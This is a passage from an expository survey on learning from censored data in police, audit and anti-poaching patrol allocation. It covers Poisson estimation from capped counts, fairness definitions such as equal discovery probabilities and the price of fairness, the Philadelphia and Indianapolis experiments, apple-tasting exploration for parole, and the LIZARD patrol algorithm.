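Ganchev and colleagues had 30 trading days of orders that a US brokerage sent to four dark pools for 12 stocks. About 84 percent of the orders sold nothing, and 11 percent of the observations were capped. The records could not show how other ways of splitting the orders would have performed, so the researchers built a simulator from the records.

They first compared five models of how many shares each pool could take, fitting them to half the data and testing them on the rest. Kaplan–Meier fitted the first half best but predicted the second half poorly, because it followed chance patterns in sparse data. The best model had a separate probability for zero shares and a power law for larger numbers, which allows for occasional extreme values. It was best for 28 of the 48 combinations of stock and pool, while a Poisson model with the same adjustment for zero was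 best for none.

The simulator used the power-law model, and so did the algorithm in the test. It therefore estimated the model's parameters after each order instead of using Kaplan–Meier. After 2,000 orders, it did almost as well as a trader who knew the true distributions:

| Method | Share of an 8,000-share order sold | Share of a 1,000-share order sold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split among pools | 10.0% | 13.1% |
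| Raising a pool's weight whenever it sells anything | 11.9% | 17.2% |
| Estimating distributions and allocating greedily | 13.5% | 18.7% |
| Greedy allocation with the true distributions | 13.6% | 19.4% |

The second method sometimes performed worse as it gathered more data. This happened when a pool usually took no shares but occasionally took many, like district B in the earlier example. The method counted only whether a pool had sold any shares, so it undervalued such pools.

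As Ganchev and colleagues acknowledge, the test favoured the learning algorithm because it used the correct form of the distributions. The test shows that alternating between estimation and allocation can work quickly under that condition, but it doesn't measure how much worse the algorithm would perform with a wrong model.

### Assuming a Poisson distribution

Elzayn and colleagues assumed that the number of offences in each district follows a Poisson distribution. They had proved that without an assumption about the distribution, guaranteeing a fair allocation can require sending a large part of the force to each district in turn. The mean $\lambda$ of a Poisson distribution determines the probability of every count, so even low counts can be used to estimate how often high ones occur.

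If $v$ officers find $o$ offences, the probability of that record is

$$P(o\mid\lambda,v)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\lambda^o e^{-\lambda}}{o!} & \text{if } o<v\\[2mm] 1-\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{v-1}\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!} & \text{if } o=v\end{cases}$$

The first line applies when some officers were idle, so the count is complete. The second applies when none were idle, and gives the probability of at least $v$ offences. Multiplying the probabilities for all the days gives the likelihood of the records, and the estimate of $\lambda$ is the value that maximizes it. For the ten days above, this is about 2.5 offences a day. The Poisson model also gives an 11 percent chance of five or more offences in a day, which the Kaplan–Meier estimate cannot provide.

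The algorithm repeats a daily cycle:

1. On the first day, it divides the officers equally.
2. It adds each district's finds and number of officers to the records.
3. It re-estimates $\lambda$ for every district, within limits $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ set in advance.
4. It calculates the best allocation for those estimates, subject to a fairness constraint covered in the next section, and uses it the following day.

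If the new allocation gives any district zero officers, the algorithm repeats the previous day's allocation instead. Without this rule, a district with a low early estimate could lose all its officers and produce no more data, so the error would become permanent. The rule works only if an earlier allocation covered every district. When a force has fewer officers than districts, no allocation can cover every district, and the equal split on the first day rounds down to zero.

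Elzayn and colleagues proved that the estimates converge if the Poisson assumption holds and every true mean $\lambda_i^*$ lies within the limits. For $G$ districts, the number of days required is, apart from logarithmic factors, of the order of

$$\frac{\ln(G/\delta)}{\eta(\epsilon)^2}$$

After that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate satisfies $|\hat\lambda_i-\lambda_i^*|\le\epsilon$. The quantity $\eta(\epsilon)$ measures how much worse the expected fit becomes when an estimate is wrong by $\epsilon$. As the estimates improve, the allocation approaches the best one that meets the fairness constraint. The proof holds even when each day's allocation depends on earlier discoveries, and it extends to other distributions with a single unknown parameter.

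The theorem requires only one officer per district, but $\eta(\epsilon)$ can then be tiny. In a district with a mean of eight offences a day, a lone officer has an idle day about once in eight years. Until then, the records are the same as with a mean of 80.

### Five officers and a mean of eight

With five officers in that district, about 90 percent of days are capped. The officers find an average of 4.84 offences a day, which makes crime there look almost under control.

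The share of capped days is more informative. Under the Poisson assumption, each mean implies a different share:

| True mean | Capped days | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71% | 4.48 |
| 8 | 90% | 4.84 |
| 10 | 97% | 4.96 |
| 12 | 99% | 4.99 |

If 90 percent of days are capped, the estimate is therefore 8. When the assumption is true, the cap reduces accuracy surprisingly little. After a year, the standard error is about 0.27, compared with 0.15 if the police knew every count.

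Estimates from short periods are less reliable. In a 30-day month, the police should expect 27 capped days. If they saw 26, the estimate would be about 7.5, and if they saw 29, it would be about 9.8. In about 4 percent of months, all 30 days are capped. The likelihood then keeps rising with $\lambda$, so the estimate is whatever upper limit the force chose for $\lambda$.

### When the count is not Poisson

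Five officers can record at most five offences a day, so any conclusion about larger counts rests on the Poisson assumption. Two other districts could have counts from zero to four exactly as often as the Poisson district. If every capped day had exactly five offences in one and 50 in the other, their true means would be 4.84 and about 45. With five officers, all three districts would produce the same records, and the Poisson method would estimate a mean of 8 for each. Without the assumption, the records show only that the mean is at least 4.84.

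A less extreme departure from the Poisson assumption also causes a large error. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but real crime counts often vary more. *On a flexible construction of a negative binomial model* (2018) examines 20 years of monthly counts of offensive conduct reports in Blacktown, Australia. The counts had a mean of 9.3 and a variance of 24.3.

Suppose the number of offences a day in a district follows a negative binomial distribution, a standard model for such counts, with a mean of 8 and a variance of 24. Quiet days are more common than in a Poisson district with the same mean, so five officers reach their cap on only 74 percent of days. The Poisson method would estimate about 6 offences a day, a quarter too low, even with unlimited data.

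Elzayn and colleagues considered the Poisson distribution a good approximation for reported crime in Philadelphia, but the standard deviations in their appendix imply variances of 1.8 to 4.3 times the mean. When they ran their algorithm on these data, its estimates were too low in every district. They say the estimates had not yet converged, but the excess variance would also lower them, and more data would not remove that part of the error.

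A force can partly check the assumption by comparing its uncapped days with the Poisson prediction. In the negative binomial example, days with no offences would be about five times as common as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6 predicts. Even if the Poisson distribution fits the counts below the cap, it may not fit those above it.

Assigning more officers on a few days would provide direct evidence of the hidden crime counts. Kumar and Mouchtaki calculated the value of the equivalent, days with ample stock, for a shop that uses Kaplan–Meier to decide how much to stock. With 50 capped sales records, replacing one with a record from a day of ample stock reduced the worst-case regret by about 23.5 percent, and replacing five reduced it by about 61 percent. Without any such records, the estimator's performance levelled off after a few tens of observations.

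### When crime rates change

Both methods give old and recent days equal weight. Suppose a district's mean rises from 4 offences a day in the first year to 8 in the second, with five officers throughout. If the police combine both years, the Poisson method estimates a mean of about 5.3. This is well below the current rate of 8. It is also below the two-year average of 6, because the cap hides more of the second year's crime.

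Using only recent records reduces this error but increases the effect of chance. With the last 30 days, the standard error for a mean of 8 is about 0.94 instead of 0.27. A police force would have to choose a period short enough to follow real changes but long enough to avoid moving officers in response to noise.

Patrols may also change the distribution of crime counts. If a fifth officer deters some offenders, records from days with two officers and days with five come from different distributions. Elzayn and colleagues assume that patrols have no such effect and leave the problem to later work.

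### When officers miss offences below the cap

Both methods treat the count as complete whenever an officer is idle. But idle officers can still miss offences, much as O'Kelly and colleagues' search teams missed most of the snares.

Capped Poisson records, like uncapped counts, reveal only the product of the mean and the discovery probability. A district with five officers, 40 offences a day and a 20 percent discovery probability would therefore get an estimate of 8 offences a day. The method corrects for offences missed because officers are too busy, but not for those they never notice.

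The greedy rule can still use such estimates to maximise the number of offences found, because it needs only the number that officers would find. But a force cannot use the estimates to compare crime between districts where discovery probabilities differ.

Repeated searches of the same area can help estimate the discovery probability. O'Kelly and colleagues tried two statistical models, the simpler of which needs only the number of snares found on each visit, not a record of which ones. But it assumes every snare in a plot is equally easy to find. They also assumed that the true number of snares per plot followed a Poisson distribution.

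## Equal chances of detection across districts and what they cost

Even a force that knew how much crime each district had would still have to decide what counts as a fair division of its officers. Researchers have proposed several rules, which often conflict:

| Rule | What it makes equal | Whom it mainly protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols in proportion to crime | Patrols per offence | Victims in high-crime districts | How often innocent residents meet the police |
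| Patrols in proportion to population | Patrols per resident | Residents of districts that police would otherwise single out | Differences in crime |
| Equal patrols for racial groups | Patrols per member of each group | Groups that would otherwise get more patrols than others | Differences in crime, and differences within each group |
| Equal discovery probabilities | An offender's chance of detection | Offenders in heavily policed districts and victims in neglected ones | People who have committed no offence |

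Ensign and colleagues' filter is meant to allocate patrols in proportion to crime. Elzayn and colleagues instead want two people who commit the same crime in different districts to have roughly the same chance of arrest. They adapted this from equality of opportunity, a standard in machine learning under which equally qualified people should have the same chance of a loan or a job, whatever group they belong to.

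Equal discovery probabilities amount to patrols in proportion to population under random stops, and roughly to patrols in proportion to crime under capped discovery.

### People who have done nothing

Elzayn and colleagues call their definition minimal because it does not limit how police treat people who have committed no offence. This omission matters whenever police stop innocent people while looking for offenders.

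Suppose districts A and B each have 1,000 residents, and 20 people in A and 10 in B carry illegal weapons. Police stop people who look suspicious, and in both districts one stop in ten finds a weapon. To catch half the carriers in each district, police need 100 stops in A and 50 in B. If they stop nobody twice, they will stop 90 innocent people in A and 45 in B, or about 9 percent of innocent residents in A and 4.5 percent in B.

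Dividing the 150 stops equally would bring both figures to about 7 percent, but police would then catch 37.5 percent of the carriers in A and 75 percent of those in B. The force can treat offenders equally across districts or innocent residents equally across districts, but not both. If stops were random, meeting one goal would also meet the other, because everyone in a district would have the same chance of being stopped.

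Purves argues in *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* that such a burden can be unfair even if the software is accurate and reduces crime. A common reply is that residents of heavily patrolled districts also gain the most from the reduction. Purves answers that people have the authority to refuse a risky intervention made on their behalf, so the benefits count in favour of the intervention only if the affected community agrees to it. He recommends that police seek this agreement and prefer measures other than enforcement. Residents of a district may disagree, however, so a police force would need a way to decide whose consent is enough.

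In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare forecasting software with evenly spaced cameras that show police where a crime has just happened. If more crime happens in minority neighbourhoods, both systems will send more officers there and expose innocent residents to more stops, searches and use of force. Police could equalise the two systems' error rates by demanding stronger evidence before acting on a forecast, but Loi and colleagues think the forecasts would still be less fair than the cameras.

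Their test is whether the evidence would still indicate crime in a society without injustices such as segregation and disinvestment. Camera footage would, but they expect past crime locations to lose most of their predictive value, except in places like stations and nightlife districts. They want police to be more cautious about enforcement when the evidence fails this test. A single PredPol forecast might pass in part, because burglars would probably still return to the same house in a just society, but a neighbourhood's high background rate might disappear.

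### How much difference the rule allows

The definition of Elzayn and colleagues starts with the share of offences that officers discover each day. If district $i$ has $c_i$ offences and $v_i$ officers, its discovery probability is

$$f_i(v_i)=E\left[\frac{\text{offences discovered}}{c_i}\right]$$

where $E$ is the average over days. An allocation is $\alpha$-fair if every pair of districts satisfies

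$$|f_i(v_i)-f_j(v_j)|\le\alpha$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 requires exactly equal chances, 0.05 allows a gap of five percentage points, and 1 allows anything.

Suppose A has 20 offences every day and B has 10, and a force has 15 officers who can each deal with one. Under capped discovery, several divisions find the same number of offences:

| Officers in A and B | Offences found | Chance of detection in A | Chance of detection in B |
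|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 15 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 and 0 | 15 | 75% | 0% |
| 5 and 10 | 15 | 25% | 100% |

The force can choose 10 and 5 without losing anything, because every officer is busy in all three cases.

If the daily counts instead follow Poisson distributions with means of 20 and 10, the same division gives detection chances of about 53 and 55 percent. A division of 11 and 4 finds the most offences, because B's fifth officer would be idle on more days than A's eleventh. It finds only about one extra offence every eight weeks, but widens the gap between the districts' detection chances from two percentage points to 13.

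### Finding the best fair allocation

If the force knows these distributions, the algorithm by Elzayn and colleagues finds the $\alpha$-fair allocation that discovers the most offences. With 15 officers and $\alpha$ set to 0.05, it works as follows:

1. It guesses which district has the highest discovery probability and how many officers that district gets. One guess is B with five officers, which gives 55 percent.
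2. It calculates how many officers every other district may have. A must be between 50 and 55 percent, which requires exactly ten officers, since nine would give 47 percent and eleven would give 58.
3. It gives each district its minimum, and drops the guess if the total exceeds the size of the force.
4. It assigns any remaining officers one at a time, each to the place where the next officer is most likely to find an offence, without exceeding any district's maximum.
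5. It repeats these steps for every possible guess and keeps the allocation with the most expected finds.

For 21 districts and 500 officers there are 10,521 guesses, which a computer can check easily.

A stricter limit can leave most officers unused. With $\alpha$ set to 0.01 in the same example, no division of all 15 officers is fair enough, including the earlier split of 10 and 5. The best fair allocation sends two officers to A and one to B and leaves the other twelve unused. The officers find three offences a day instead of 15. The chances of detection are almost equal, at about 11 percent, but far lower in both districts than before.

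The force can assign only whole officers, but it could approximate fractions by varying the numbers from day to day. Elzayn and colleagues describe a linear programme, a standard optimisation method, that chooses the probability of sending each possible number of officers to each district. It keeps the total within the force's size only on average, so on some days it may call for more officers than the force has.

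### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the most offences that police could find under any allocation, divided by the most they could find under a fair one. A price of 1 means that fairness doesn't lower the maximum number of offences found, and a price of 2 means that it halves that number.

In simple examples, the price of fairness is higher with random stops than with capped discovery. Suppose districts A and B each have 10,000 residents, with 200 offenders in A and 100 in B, and police can stop 100 people. Making all 100 stops in A finds two offenders on average. Splitting the stops equally gives every offender a 0.5 percent chance of detection but finds only 1.5 on average, so the price of fairness is 2/1.5, or about 1.33.

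A force could avoid that loss by setting $\alpha$ to 0.01. Sending every officer to A gives offenders there a 1 percent chance of detection and offenders in B none, a gap of one percentage point. A limit of five points would therefore rule out no allocation of officers, though it sounds strict. When detection is rare, a limit on the ratio between the districts' chances of detection would protect them better than a limit on the difference.

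Elzayn and colleagues calculated the worst possible price under random stops. Let $M$ be the city's population, $m_1$ the population of the district with the highest proportion of offenders, and $V$ the number of stops. They assume that no district has fewer residents than there are stops. The worst-case price is then

$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } V/m_1\le\alpha\\[2mm] \dfrac{M}{m_1+\alpha(M-m_1)} & \text{if } V/m_1>\alpha\end{cases}$$

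In the first case, the force can make every stop in the district with the highest proportion of offenders without breaking the limit. In the second, the worst outcome occurs when all the offenders live in that district, because stops elsewhere then find nobody. With 21 equally populated districts, the price can reach 21 when $\alpha = 0$, and the formula gives 10.5 when $\alpha = 0.05$.

The proof reaches the second figure only when the police can make as many stops as a district has residents. A force with fewer stops would lose less for the same positive $\alpha$, so the formula is best read as an upper limit for a city where almost all offenders live in one place.

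### Counting offenders instead of days

In *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2019) objected that the definition weights days equally rather than people. They replaced it with the average number of people served divided by the average number who needed the service. In policing, this is the share of all offences that officers discover.

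The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose a district with one officer has one offence on half its days and nine on the other half. The officer catches the only offender on quiet days and one in nine on busy days, so the daily chance of detection averages 56 percent. But the officer catches only two of every ten offenders overall, because most offences happen on busy days. A second district with one officer and five offences every day has a 20 percent chance under either definition. The districts are therefore equal when the chance is calculated per offender, but 36 points apart when it is averaged over days. The per-offender definition is closer to the principle that two people who commit the same offence should have the same chance of arrest.

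Donahue and Kleinberg show that under capped discovery, the price of fairness has no upper limit if officers cannot be split between districts, whatever value of $\alpha$ below 1 the force chooses. If officers can be split, the price is at most $1/\alpha$. Suppose the force starts with the allocation that finds the most offences, then removes officers from each district where they catch more than a share $\alpha$ of offences until they catch exactly that share. Every district's share is then between 0 and $\alpha$, so no two districts differ by more than the permitted $\alpha$. Each district also keeps at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its original finds. The force can reassign the removed officers without breaking the limit or finding fewer offences.

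This guarantee no longer holds when the chances must be exactly equal. Suppose district A has 19 offences on half of all days and none on the others, while district B has 361 offences on one day in 38 and none on the rest. Both average 9.5 offences a day. A force that sends all 19 of its officers to A finds 9.5 offences a day. Equal chances would require 0.95 officers in A and 18.05 in B, who would together find only 0.95 offences a day, a tenth as many, because the officers in B have nothing to do on most days. More extreme examples can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

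When crime follows more regular patterns, police can equalise chances of detection without finding fewer offences. Donahue and Kleinberg proved that the price of fairness is exactly 1 if the districts' crime distributions have the same shape and differ only in scale, as with exponential distributions or Weibull distributions that share a shape parameter. Assigning officers in proportion to each district's average crime then both finds the most offences and gives offenders equal chances of detection. For power-law distributions, which allow for rare but enormous counts, the price of fairness can exceed 1 but stays below a fixed limit for a given number of districts.

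Poisson distributions do not exactly fit the case where equal chances of detection cause no loss in total detections, because larger districts have steadier daily counts relative to their size. The loss can still be tiny, as in the example with 11 and 4 officers.

### Why a force cannot certify fairness from low counts

Checking whether an allocation is fair requires knowing the discovery probability, which depends on how many offences officers missed. Elzayn and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly fair allocation for every pattern of crime unless it sends a very large number of officers to each district in turn.

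The proof constructs two patterns of crime that produce identical records. For example, in a district of 100 residents with $\alpha$ set to 0.001, the two patterns have the same counts, all below 49, on 80 percent of days. On the other 20 percent, 49 residents offend under one pattern and all 100 under the other.

With 49 officers or fewer, the records are the same under both patterns. To tell the patterns apart, the police need 50 officers there on one of the unusual days. They would then find 49 offences and have one idle officer under the first pattern, but find 50 and have nobody idle under the second. To have a 95 percent chance of covering at least one unusual day, they must send 50 officers on about 14 days.

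The difference affects fairness even if the force ends up assigning only one officer to the district. On the unusual days, that officer catches one offender in 49 under one pattern and one in 100 under the other. Averaged over all days, the discovery probabilities differ by about 0.2 percentage points, twice the permitted gap. An allocation that is fair under one pattern may therefore be unfair under the other.

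In general, for a district with $m_i$ residents and an error probability of $\delta$, the algorithm must send at least $m_i/2$ officers for

$$\frac{k\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha m_i}$$

days, where $k$ is a constant. It must do this in every district. If the largest district has more than twice as many residents as the force has officers, no algorithm can give the guarantee.

The theorem covers only values of $\alpha$ below $1/(2m^*)$, where $m^*$ is the population of the largest district. If that district has 50,000 people, the allowed gap is below one-thousandth of a percentage point, which no police force would demand. But a similar problem can occur at ordinary values of $\alpha$. In the earlier example, a district's five officers were all busy on 90 percent of days. Those days could have had five offences each or 50, and the records would be identical, though officers would have caught every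 offender on those days in the first case and only a tenth of them in the second.

Elzayn and colleagues thought it unreasonable to send most of a police force to one district after another just to learn about each one, so their fairness guarantee relies on the Poisson assumption instead.

### The Philadelphia experiment

Elzayn and colleagues tested their method on crimes reported to the Philadelphia police between 2006 and 2016. They combined all offences, from rape and arson to gambling and fraud. They excluded the airport, the parks and two districts that had closed. The remaining 21 districts averaged between 7.36 and 43.5 incidents a day. The paper gives an overall average of 563.88 incidents a day, but the district averages in its table add up to about 513. The higher figure may include the excluded districts.

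The experiment used the observed frequency of each daily count as the true distribution and assumed capped discovery. In the first part, the algorithm was given these frequencies, so any loss in discoveries came from the fairness limit alone. With 50 officers, there was no loss if the limit on the gap between districts' chances of detection was at least ten percentage points. With 400 officers, a limit of four points was enough.

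The result for 50 officers is weaker than it looks, because a force that small can catch only about one offence in ten. It could leave a district without any officers and still satisfy a ten-point limit, as long as no other district's chance of detection exceeded 10 percent. The result for 400 officers is more impressive, because they could catch most of the recorded offences, and a four-point gap is small by comparison.

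With few officers, tighter limits could greatly reduce the number of offences caught. In the district with 7.36 incidents a day, one officer catches roughly one offence in seven, so adding or removing that officer changes the chance of detection by about 14 percentage points. For some small values of $\alpha$, no allocation of whole officers was fair.

In the second part, the algorithm had to learn the distributions from capped counts over 2,000 rounds, or about five and a half years of daily patrols. The researchers repeated this for different numbers of officers and for limits between 0 and 0.15. The learned allocations found nearly as many offences as those calculated from the true frequencies, but had larger gaps between districts. Both results improved as the number of officers rose, because fewer counts were capped.

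In one run with 500 officers and a limit of five points, performance reached the level expected under the Poisson assumption well before the end of the 2,000 rounds. The number of finds approached its best level sooner than the gap between districts approached its target.

The algorithm underestimated crime in every district, but its estimates had a correlation of 0.9975 with the true rates, so it could still distinguish busy districts from quiet ones and divide officers sensibly. Fairness is harder to achieve with such estimates because discovery probabilities depend on the actual amount of crime as well as on how districts compare.

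The formal guarantee is weak for an experiment of this size. Let $D$ be the largest error in the probability that any estimated distribution assigns to a set of daily counts. Elzayn and colleagues proved that the gap between districts is at most $\alpha+4D$. With $G$ districts and $V$ officers, the officers find at most $4DGV$ fewer offences than they would under the best allocation that limits the gap to $\alpha-4D$. For 21 districts and 500 officers, even an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 420 offences a day. The simulation is therefore better evidence than the theorem that the method can work.

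The researchers acknowledge that the experiment also used reported crime in place of true crime. Suppose two districts each record 20 offences a day, but one records 80 percent of its offences and the other 40 percent. Their true totals are 25 and 50. With ten officers in each district, every offender appears from the records to have a 50 percent chance of detection, but the real chances are 40 and 20 percent. The Philadelphia results estimate how many fewer offences police would detect under a fair allocation, assuming that all crime is reported and that officers could find all of it. They do not establish that offenders in Philadelphia would have had equal chances of arrest.

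### Equal patrols for racial groups

A force can also measure fairness by how much policing each racial group receives. *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (Mohler, Raje and colleagues, 2018) built this measure into the self-exciting model. PredPol chose not to adopt this version, which spreads policing more evenly but is less accurate.

For each group $m$, they calculated $p_m$, the average share of its members who lived in the day's hotspots. They then added up the squared differences between groups:

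$$F=\sum_{m>m'}(p_m-p_{m'})^2$$

Ordinary estimation chooses the parameters that maximise the log-likelihood $\mathcal L$, a measure of how well the model fits past crimes. The fair version maximises

$$\mathcal L-\chi F$$

where a larger $\chi$ puts more weight on equality. The model's background rate depends on each square's past crime and on how many white, Black and Hispanic people live there. The software can therefore reduce differences in patrols by changing the weight it gives to the racial make-up of a square.

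Mohler and colleagues trained both versions on 2012 crimes in Indianapolis and tested them on 2013. Each day they marked the 50 highest-ranked 300-metre squares as hotspots. They made separate forecasts for aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft. Under the ordinary model, patrols per Black resident were 1.5 to 2.5 times the level for white residents. The penalty made patrols almost equal for robbery and car theft. For assault and burglary, patrols per Black or Hispanic resident were still 20 to 35 percent higher than for white residents, because they had fixed $\chi$ in advance instead of adjusting it for each crime.

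The ordinary model's accuracy score was 30 to 250 percent higher than the fair model's, depending on the crime. Since both models covered the same area, the fair model's hotspots contained 23 to 71 percent fewer crimes. The fair model was still at least six times as accurate as choosing squares at random.

Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on why recorded crime differs between groups. If biased arrests explain the difference, part of the accuracy is lost only because the model stops reproducing the bias. If people in minority neighbourhoods suffer more crime, the penalty takes protection away from victims. Mohler and colleagues make this point and leave the choice to others. The offences they tested are mostly ones that victims report, so the risk of reducing victims' protection is serious.

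The measure also counts the people who live in an area rather than the people the police meet there. The fair model moved hotspots towards the city centre, where many of the people on the street may live elsewhere. Patrols that are equal by home address could therefore still lead to unequal stops.

Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, limited racial inequality with a linear programme instead of a penalty. In his hypothetical example, the patrolled areas contained 17 crimes instead of 30 when patrols had to match the resident population. He expects similarly large losses in many places. He sees more promise in a looser limit that would let a department show that its software does not worsen existing racial disparities.

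The relationship between fairness and accuracy is less predictable when researchers compare forecasting methods than when they add a fairness constraint to one. In Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found that accuracy rose with equality between neighbourhoods but had no clear relationship with the racial gap.

### Estimating the hidden level of crime

Mashiat and colleagues proposed PropFair, a method intended to remove the influence of past policing and race from the data before allocating officers. It uses a causal model, which specifies how quantities affect one another. The model assumes that each police beat has a hidden, constant level of criminal activity. This level and the number of officers affect both arrests and "concerning" crime. Arrests also depend on the size of the minority population.

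PropFair estimates the hidden levels and the strength of these effects from past patrols, stops, arrests and crimes. It then chooses the division of officers that should leave the smallest amount of concerning crime. Two beats that differ only in past patrols or minority population should therefore get the same number of officers. Their discovery probabilities may still differ, since the method is not designed to equalise them.

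In the two-beat simulation described earlier, PropFair came closer to the best possible division of officers than the methods that followed arrests or crimes. Semsar and colleagues report that it gave the beat with less crime about 4.5 of the ten officers. But Mashiat and colleagues generated the data from the same causal model that PropFair uses, so the test shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true. Although they also obtained police deployment records from Chicago, they compared the methods in simulation. A real police force would need to know how race affects arrests, and an error in that estimate would directly distort the estimated level of crime.

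A division that is fair at first may also become unfair as new records arrive. *FairSense* (2025) describes a simulation that sends patrols to the 50 highest-ranked squares and makes discoveries more likely near them. It tracks how much differences in over-policing between districts grow over time, which a fairness check on a single day would miss.

### When police know less about one district

Equal chances of detection can make policing much less efficient if police are much better at finding offenders in one district than in another. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) studied this problem for scarce goods such as medical appointments and places in school programmes. They found that when predictions are worse for one group, equality of opportunity can send most of the resources to that group, and that the price of fairness, a measure of the efficiency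 lost, has no upper limit.

Suppose districts A and B have the same population and 100 offenders each, and the police can make 100 checks. Because the police have good information in A, half the checks there find an offender, compared with 1 percent in B. Making every check in A finds 50 offenders. To give offenders in both districts an equal chance of detection, the police must make about two checks in A and 98 in B. They would then find about one offender in each district, so the total would be about 25 times smaller. They would also check about 97 innocent people in B and one in A.

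Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two alternatives that limit the loss in total successes. Proportional fairness maximises the product of the groups' successes, adjusted for group size, so neglecting any group completely brings the product to zero. The other alternative counts only the offenders the police could have caught in each group by giving it all their resources, which in this example is 50 in A and one in B. It requires the police to catch the same share of each number.

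Both alternatives divide the checks equally here and find 25.5 offenders, about half the maximum. More innocent people are still checked in B than in A, but the gap is much smaller, with about 50 checked in B and 25 in A. Under this compromise, however, offenders in A are 50 times as likely to be caught as offenders in B. The rule takes the police's poor information about B as given, even if the information is poor because they have rarely patrolled there.

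## Using some patrols and audits to learn

In exploration, an agency sends some patrols or audits where it expects to find less, giving up finds now to gain information for better decisions later. Suppose a patrol finds two offences a day in district A. The police think there is a 90 percent chance that it would find one a day in district B and a 10 percent chance that it would find three. Ten days in B are enough to tell, but the patrol would find eight fewer offences on average than if it had stayed in A. If B turns out to yield three a day, the patrol can stay there and find one extra offence a day for the other 355 days of the year. Given the 10 percent chance of this, the expected gain is 35.5 finds. If the operation lasted only 30 days, the expected gain would be two finds, fewer than the eight lost in the trial.

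### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) defines a simple version of the problem. A learner examines apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one. The learner can only find out whether an apple was good by tasting it, so it never learns which of the discarded apples were good.

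Ensign and colleagues applied this to parole, where releasing a prisoner corresponds to tasting an apple. A parole board makes a mistake if it releases someone who reoffends or detains someone who would not have reoffended, but it never finds out about the second kind of mistake.

Their solution starts with a classifier that predicts whether each prisoner will reoffend and updates after each observed mistake. If it predicts no new crime, the board releases the prisoner. If it predicts a crime, the board usually keeps the prisoner in custody, but with a small probability $p$ it releases the prisoner anyway and sees whether they reoffend.

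Let $M_+$ be the most wrongful releases the classifier would make if it learned the outcome of every case, and $M_-$ the most needless detentions. For $T$ prisoners, the expected number of mistakes has three parts:

- The classifier's own predictions cause at most $M_+$ wrongful releases.
- The random overrides cause at most $pT$ more, even if everyone released this way reoffends.
- The classifier repeats each error that causes needless detentions until an override reveals it, which takes $1/p$ cases on average. It has at most $M_-$ such errors to correct, so this adds at most $M_-/p$ mistakes.

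The total is smallest when $p=\sqrt{M_-/T}$, which gives the bound

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{TM_-}$$

If $M_+$ is 20 and $M_-$ is 25, a board with 10,000 cases should override 5 percent of the classifier's predictions of crime. The bound is 1,020 mistakes, or about one case in ten. With a million cases, the override probability falls to 0.5 percent and the bound to about one case in a hundred. With only 100 cases, the bound guarantees nothing, because it is 120 mistakes, more than the number of cases.

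The calculation treats a wrongful release and a needless detention as equally bad. If a wrongful release is four times as bad, the best override probability is half as large. The calculation also assumes that releasing someone shows whether they reoffend, but studies often measure reoffending by new arrests, which depend on where the police are.

The bound requires some rule that predicts every case correctly, but people are not that predictable. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) proves that regret still grows roughly like $\sqrt T$ when no rule is perfect. It also shows that learning is harder when good apples are rare than when rotten ones are. If exactly one variety out of an unlimited number is rotten, the learner can taste everything until it finds that variety and make only one mistake, whereas if exactly one is good, the number of mistakes grows like $\sqrt T$. A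 tax agency looking for one unusual fraud among endless varieties of honest return faces the second case.

Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that releasing prisoners at random may not be acceptable, but they point out that courts already create some randomness by assigning cases to judges at random. If two of ten judges would release a certain kind of prisoner, random assignment releases 20 percent of those prisoners and shows how they behave. However, they say the judges' average release rate would have to be close to one half for every kind of case to match the random releases their algorithm recommends. The rate is probably far lower for convicted murderers, and if no judge would release a prisoner, the court can't learn how that prisoner would have behaved.

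A later paper, *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024), gives a widely applicable method that uses no randomness and still keeps mistakes close to $\sqrt T$ when a perfect rule exists. With such a method, a board could give a reason other than a coin toss for each release, though it would still have to release some people to learn. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner also chooses which case to judge next, which is closer to the position of a tax agency that has all the year's returns available.

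### Patrols against poaching

Rangers find snares only where they walk, and many parks have few records of past patrols. For example, a part of the Bolivian Amazon that became a national park in 2019 had illegal logging but no patrol data. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (Xu, Bondi and colleagues, 2021) estimated from a simulation that rangers would need six years of records to accurately identify the ten most important of 100 locations.

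They developed an algorithm called LIZARD that plans patrols for finding snares and for learning at the same time. It divides a park into squares of one kilometre and decides how long rangers should spend in each. For every square and length of patrol, it calculates an optimistic estimate of the chance of finding signs of poaching:

$$\bar\mu+\sqrt{\frac{3\ln t}{2n}}$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the share of past patrols of that length that found something, $n$ is the number of such patrols and $t$ is the number of days so far. The square root is large when $n$ is small. A square can therefore have a high estimate because rangers have often found something there or because they have rarely looked. Each day the algorithm considers the plans that fit the available hours and chooses the one with the highest total estimate.

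Under this rule alone, rangers would have to visit every unfamiliar square many times. LIZARD avoids many of those visits by assuming that squares with similar terrain, forest cover and animal density have similar amounts of poaching. Suppose that by day 200, rangers have found snares on 20 of 100 patrols in one square. Its optimistic estimate is 0.20 + 0.28, or 0.48. A similar square has had four patrols and no finds, so its own estimate is 1.41, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. If the two squares' chances of a find can differ by at most 0.10, the second square's estimate falls to 0.58 without another visit.

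LIZARD also assumes that a longer patrol never finds less than a shorter one, so an upper limit for a two-hour patrol is also an upper limit for a one-hour patrol. The formula in the paper has the two patrol lengths reversed, apparently by mistake. The algorithm does not require diminishing returns, so an extra hour may add more than the hour before it.

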